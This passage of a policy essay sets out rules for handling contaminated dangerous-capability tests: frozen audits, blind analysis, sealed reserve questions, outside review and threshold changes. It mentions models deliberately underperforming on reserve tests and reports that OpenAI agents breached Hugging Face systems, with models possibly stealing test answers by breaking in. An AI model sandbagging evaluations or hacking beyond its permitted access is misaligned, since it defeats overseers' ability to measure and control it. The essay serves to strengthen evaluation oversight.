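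In Europe, developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Commission's powers to enforce the act began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The code's most developed rule on faulty scores covers scores that are too low. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the rule as requiring companies to use methods that minimize the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. The code appears to have no procedure for a developer that thinks a score is too high.

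California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law has no rule on contaminated tests, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer therefore couldn't lawfully invent a leak, but it could cite a real one when that was convenient.

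SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that voluntarily added a contamination rule to its framework would be legally bound by it. The company could later change the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. To stop a company from applying a new rule after seeing a bad score, the framework would have to specify that the version in force when testing began governs the result.

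### What medicine and physics have learned

Pre-registration seems to have made medical trials less likely to find a benefit. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

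Registering a plan also doesn't ensure that people follow it. In a project called COMPare, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in leading medical journals against their registered plans. They found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to justify writing to the journal. An AI developer's plan would likewise achieve little unless someone compared it with what the developer later did.

Physicists use a related method called blind analysis, which Klein and Roodman describe in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005). In one version, a computer adds a secret number to the result. The team decides which data to discard and what corrections to make, and only then removes the secret number. Unlike someone who fixes a plan in advance, the team can look at the data and respond to unforeseen problems. Because its members don't know the true result, they can't tell which choices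 would move it toward the value they want.

This suits contamination well, since some leaks become visible only after the model has taken the test. Software could show auditors the model's logs and answers while withholding the marks and the total. An expert might still notice that most of the answers were right. To make that knowledge less useful, the software could mix in answers from several other models under random labels. The auditors would have to apply the same standard to every model without knowing which one the company wants to release.

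### Freezing the audit

A developer should finish its contamination audit and freeze the list of excluded items before anyone sees a score. Otherwise, it could choose a strict or loose definition of contamination based on which gives the better result. The developer can search the training data before the test, but lookups happen during the test, so it has to check the logs for them afterwards, before grading.

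The main weakness of fixing the rules beforehand is that staff may already have a good idea of the score. Developers test several versions of a model during training, and an engineer who knows that last month's version scored 61% can guess how thirty exclusions might change the result. The developer can reduce this problem by freezing the training-data exclusions before any version takes the test, or by having people without access to earlier scores do the audit.

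The developer also has to prove when it froze the list, without publishing the dangerous questions on it. It can do this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. The developer can later show the list to a reviewer, who recomputes the hash to confirm that nothing has changed. But a developer could publish hashes for several different lists and reveal only the one it liked, so it should have to file a single numbered plan for each round of testing.

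The plan should also name the detection method and its cutoff. Otherwise the developer could run five detectors and report whichever one cast doubt on the score. The chosen method may turn out to be a bad one, so the developer can check it beforehand on models with known exposure to test items, such as the Hubble pairs, and record how many exposed items it finds and how many clean ones it wrongly flags.

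A method that flags too many questions leaves too few for a reliable score. If it flags 100 of 200, the standard error of a score near 60% on the rest is almost 5 points, so chance could easily decide the result. The plan should set a maximum, perhaps a quarter of the questions, above which the developer can't use the remaining ones to cast doubt on a threshold crossing.

### Correcting every score the same way

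The developer should report the score both with and without the flagged items. If it reported only one, it could pick the version that supported its decision. The plan has to specify in advance what the developer will do if the two scores lead to different conclusions. If the unflagged items are easier or harder than the whole test, the plan also has to set a separate threshold for them, based on experts' results where the developer has them.

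The developer has to apply the same exclusions to any earlier model it uses as a baseline. Suppose an earlier model got 100 of the 200 questions right, or 50%, and the alarm line is 20 points higher, at 70%. It got 25 of the 30 flagged questions right and 75 of the other 170. Without the flagged questions, its score is 44% and the line should be 64%. A new model that scores 66% on the same 170 questions has crossed the corrected line. If the developer corrected only the new model's score, it would compare 66% with 70% and conclude that the model had not crossed the line.

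If the developer can no longer run the old model or find its answers to individual questions, it should use the lowest plausible baseline, because a lower baseline gives a lower alarm line. This will cause some false alarms, which gives developers a reason to keep a record of each answer.

A developer should also apply its correction to the scores it advertises. Otherwise, it could remove flagged items from a biology test to avoid safeguards while advertising an uncorrected programming score. If it had to use the same detector and cutoff for both, a method that flagged too many items would make its product look worse. Anthropic has shown that this is practical by recalculating programming scores at every possible cutoff.

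This rule discourages exaggeration but can't replace a check on the hazard score itself. Many hazard tests are private and many advertised tests are public, so the same method may flag very different shares of the two. A company might also accept a slightly lower programming score if that let it release a model months earlier.

### A reserve that works once

The best check on a suspect score is a sealed reserve of equivalent questions. If the developer writes 400 questions together and randomly assigns half to the regular test and half to the reserve, the two halves will differ in difficulty only by chance. Creating the reserve in advance also prevents the developer from writing a harder set after it sees the score. The test plan should fix the size of the reserve, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring.

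The developer should use each reserve for a single disputed result. Suppose a model's clean score is 61% and the line is 60%. With 200 questions, it has a roughly 2.6% chance of scoring low enough to be cleared under the statistical rule described below. If the developer could keep trying new reserves, that chance would rise to about 12% after five. Once a reserve has been used, its questions can move into the regular test, and someone has to write a new one.

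A reserve of multiple-choice questions needn't be expensive. WMDP cost about $55 for each question now in use, and at that price 200 more would cost around $11,000. Hacking challenges and laboratory tasks cost far more. Their difficulty also varies more, so the random split works less well when there are few of them.

Someone other than the developer should hold the reserve. A developer with access to the questions could train the model to refuse them or otherwise do badly on them. It might also do this by accident, if the questions got into its safety training data.

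### Safeguards while the question is open

Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer should apply the safeguards it promised until someone overturns the result. This gives the developer a reason to finish the investigation quickly, because it can't benefit from delay by releasing the model without safeguards in the meantime.

OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, when it tightened its controls on Astra before settling the model's rating. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI's written policy requires less than the company did for Astra. When a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises only to start work on safeguards before making a formal decision.

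The drawback is that false alarms can do harm, especially when the necessary safeguards don't exist yet, because the developer then can't release the model at all and its managers will look for a way around the rule. A deadline for running the reserve questions would limit the delay, and is another reason to write them in advance. The safeguards must not lapse automatically at the deadline, or the developer could simply wait.

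### Who decides and who finds out

An outside body should decide whether the evidence overturns a finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the developer has a financial interest in the answer. Current arrangements fall well short of this, since OpenAI and Anthropic rate their own models. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and heavily redacts the public version. That requirement doesn't apply if Anthropic concludes that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can still ask for a review.

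Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are stricter. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in the company, and the trust has to approve the choice. Anthropic also argues that third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, probably under national regulation, but it doesn't promise to accept such a ruling before then.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four research organizations study its models from inside the company. This partly fulfilled a promise of independent assessments under an agreement with the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors will mainly examine whether the models behave as intended and whether safeguards work.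 They won't decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve who joins the assessment teams and choose which employees they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

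The terms include some protection against suppressed findings. Apollo Research, one of the four organizations, is sending six people for four months and may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

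A body that ruled on contamination would need much less access than these assessors want, because it wouldn't have to judge whether the model was safe overall. It would hold the reserve and the frozen plan, receive the model's answers to each question, and check whether the results met the recorded conditions for overturning a crossing. It would still depend on the developer for the right model and honest training records, and it might hesitate to rule against a company that pays it or controls its future access. Few organizations have both the expertise and the security to hold dangerous test questions.

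The developer should then publish every dismissal without revealing any questions, giving the test, the alarm line, the scores with and without flagged items, and the reserve result. Publication would prevent a company from quietly recording a model as below the threshold after a suspect crossing. But a company could still hide a crossing by never mentioning the test, so it should list all its tests and alarm lines beforehand. If the twelve developers with safety policies used one public register, outsiders would see more cases and could notice a pattern sooner.

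### The 63% score under these rules

Suppose the company in the 200-question example had recorded all this in advance. Its audit flagged 30 questions. The company used experts' results on each question to calculate an alarm line of 60% for both the full test and the 170 unflagged questions. The model then gets 126 of the 200 right, or 63%.

If the model got 104 of the 170 unflagged questions right, it scored 61.2% on them, which still crosses the 60% line. The leak didn't change the result, so nobody needs to open the reserve. The score is too close to the line to prove that the model's ability is above it, but the company agreed before the test that a score of 60% or higher would count as crossing.

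Now suppose the model got 97 of the unflagged questions right, or 57.1%, and 29 of the 30 flagged ones. Memorization is a likely explanation for that gap. Even so, 57.1% doesn't rule out an ability of 60%, because chance could easily produce a 3-point difference on 170 questions. The company applies the safeguards and the outside body runs the reserve.

To overturn the crossing, the reserve score has to be low enough that a model at the line would rarely do so badly. One way to set this requirement is a one-sided 95% upper limit. For a score s on n questions, the limit is approximately:

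s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

The second part is an allowance for bad luck, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. If the limit is below 60%, the result is good evidence that the model's clean score is below the line. If the limit is 60% or higher, the model is still treated as having crossed the line.

| Score on unflagged questions | Reserve result | Upper limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
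| 61.2% | Not needed | – | Crossing stands |
| 57.1% | 50% on 60 questions | 60.6% | Crossing stands |
| 57.1% | 50% on 200 questions | 55.8% | Crossing overturned |

A 50% score on 60 questions leads to the opposite decision from a 50% score on 200, because the smaller test leaves too much room for chance. The company can't add another 140 questions after seeing the result, since it would do so only when the first 60 had failed to clear the model. It has to set the size of the reserve before the test is run.

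A larger reserve makes a false alarm much easier to correct. A model is cleared only if it scores no higher than 29 out of 60 or 108 out of 200 on the reserve questions. A model with a clean score of 50% would be cleared about 45% of the time with the small reserve and about 88% of the time with the large one. A model with a clean score of 57% would be cleared only about 22% of the time even with the large reserve, and raising that to 80% would take roughly 1,700 questions. These rules can therefore correct a false alarm caused by a large leak, but most models just below the line will keep their safeguards.

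These rules rarely clear a model that belongs above the 60% line. A model with a clean score of 61% has about a 36% chance of falling below 60% on the 170 unflagged questions. If it does, the 200-question reserve has a 2.6% chance of clearing it. The combined chance is about 1%, which is below the 3% error rate at which an audit stopped being worthwhile in the 100-model example, though the 3% figure assumed that the audit removed 80% of the false alarms.

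These figures account only for chance in which questions the model gets right. They don't account for the reserve being harder than the original test or the model holding back. The outside body should therefore check the transcripts for refusals and signs of deliberate underperformance before it accepts a low reserve score.

### Leaks discovered months later

A developer may find a leak long after it has frozen the audit and released the model. If the model scored above the threshold and has safeguards, the developer shouldn't remove the safeguards on the basis of a recalculated score, because it now knows which exclusions would lower the score. It can instead ask the outside body to run the reserve test. The body should test the version that customers are using, since later training may have made it more capable than the version originally tested.

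If the model stayed below the line, leaked correct answers usually mean that its clean score was even lower, so nothing has to change. But if the developer discovers that contamination had inflated the baseline, the true line may have been lower than the model's score, and the developer should apply safeguards immediately and investigate. If late evidence instead suggests that existing safeguards are unnecessary, the developer can remove them only through the reserve.

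For models subject to EU law, OpenAI already promises to update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Its examples are a change in the model's capabilities, riskier uses and a serious incident. Discovering that a test was faulty isn't among them, but the promise could cover it, since a faulty test could undermine the case just as much.

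### No fresh questions, or a leaked reserve

Some tests have no equivalent fresh items. Suitable software flaws are scarce, as OpenAI found when it retested Astra, and a set of 20 can support a conclusion only if the result is very clear. If the threshold is 60%, a model would have to solve eight or fewer of the 20 to overturn a finding that it had crossed the threshold.

When even that isn't possible, the crossing should stand. The developer can still present other evidence, such as an expert-led trial, but it would have to convince the outside body that this evidence rules the dangerous capability out. Pointing to the leak wouldn't be enough. Some false alarms will stand because there is no good test to correct them, which is a real drawback, especially for small developers that can't afford expert trials.

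The reserve is used only to overturn crossings, and leaked correct answers make that harder by raising the model's score, so a leak is less dangerous than it might seem. The greater risk is that a developer will claim a leak whenever the reserve fails to clear its model, then demand another try. The body should grant a new reserve only if it finds evidence of a leak that doesn't depend on the score, such as a copy of the questions online or in the training data.

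### Answers obtained by breaking in

A model might get the answers by breaking into a computer where someone has stored them. This is plausible because, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, the dataset-hosting site, in July 2026. If the developer applied its exclusion rule mechanically, it would drop the affected questions and report a lower score, so the model's most alarming behavior would make it look safer.

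If a model breaks into a system and steals the answers to biology questions, the developer should exclude those questions from its biology score, because stolen answers don't show what the model knows about biology. But the break-in is evidence of hacking ability, and no contamination rule should allow the developer to exclude it from the cybersecurity assessment. If the test was itself a hacking test, the finding that the model crossed the capability threshold should stand while experts examine what the model did.

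The strength of that evidence depends on the target. Guessing a weak password requires little skill. But a model that found an unknown flaw and got through a well-defended system without human help may have met OpenAI's definition of High capability, which includes automating attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets". If so, that one break-in would be better evidence than any score on practice challenges.

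The same reasoning doesn't apply to a model that searches the open web or finds a flag in a file it was free to read. The plan should distinguish these ordinary leaks from unauthorized access before the test, because afterwards a developer would have an obvious reason to describe an intrusion as a leak.

### Will fixed rules go out of date?

Anthropic gave up pre-specified tests in 2024. It argued that they might miss new dangers or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Its own experience supports this. In the policy's first year, Anthropic replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy because it thought the new ones were a better measure. It revised its definition of dangerously fast AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold was hard to put into practice.

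This is a strong objection to fixing a list of tests for years. But a developer could write a new plan for each round of testing, even the day before. It could add a better test or contamination detector at any time, as long as the change applied only to scores nobody had seen yet. It could also depart from the plan to add safeguards, since the plan exists to prevent convenient dismissals of test results.

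Contamination of a kind that nobody foresaw is harder to handle. Blind analysis helps if auditors notice the problem before they see the marks. If they notice it afterwards, the crossing stands until a reserve or other strong evidence overturns it. The developer will therefore sometimes have to keep safeguards longer than a sensible person would. It can add the new problem to its next plan, so the same problem shouldn't cause this again.

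Developers like Anthropic that make a broad argument instead of relying on cutoff scores can still use these rules. Before the test, they can record what each result would add to the argument and which results would count against their preferred conclusion. They could still weigh the evidence freely, but they couldn't decide afterwards that an unwelcome result didn't matter.

### Higher lines and easier tests

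If developers can't easily dismiss a result that crosses an alert threshold, they may try to avoid getting one. A company could raise the threshold, or choose a test on which even a dangerous model would score low. Google DeepMind's policy allows it to move an alert threshold after a model has reached it. This can be reasonable because the alert is meant to come before the danger, and the company also says it may adjust the thresholds if rapid progress makes its safety margin too small. But a company that moves the threshold after each alert may never have to act on one.

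A new threshold should therefore apply only to the next model. The developer should publish the old and new thresholds together, explain the change, and for a time report whether each model would have crossed either one. Outsiders could then see when a change had prevented an alarm, as they can with the virus-protocol threshold that Anthropic lowered before it tested Mythos Preview.

The developer can also check a new test on models it has already rated. OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability in cybersecurity, so that model should score above the cutoff on any new test for the High level. If it doesn't, the cutoff is too high, the test measures the wrong thing, or the original rating was too cautious. OpenAI would have to explain which before using the test to clear another model. This check requires a model already rated as dangerous, so it can't help with the first model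 to approach a new threshold.
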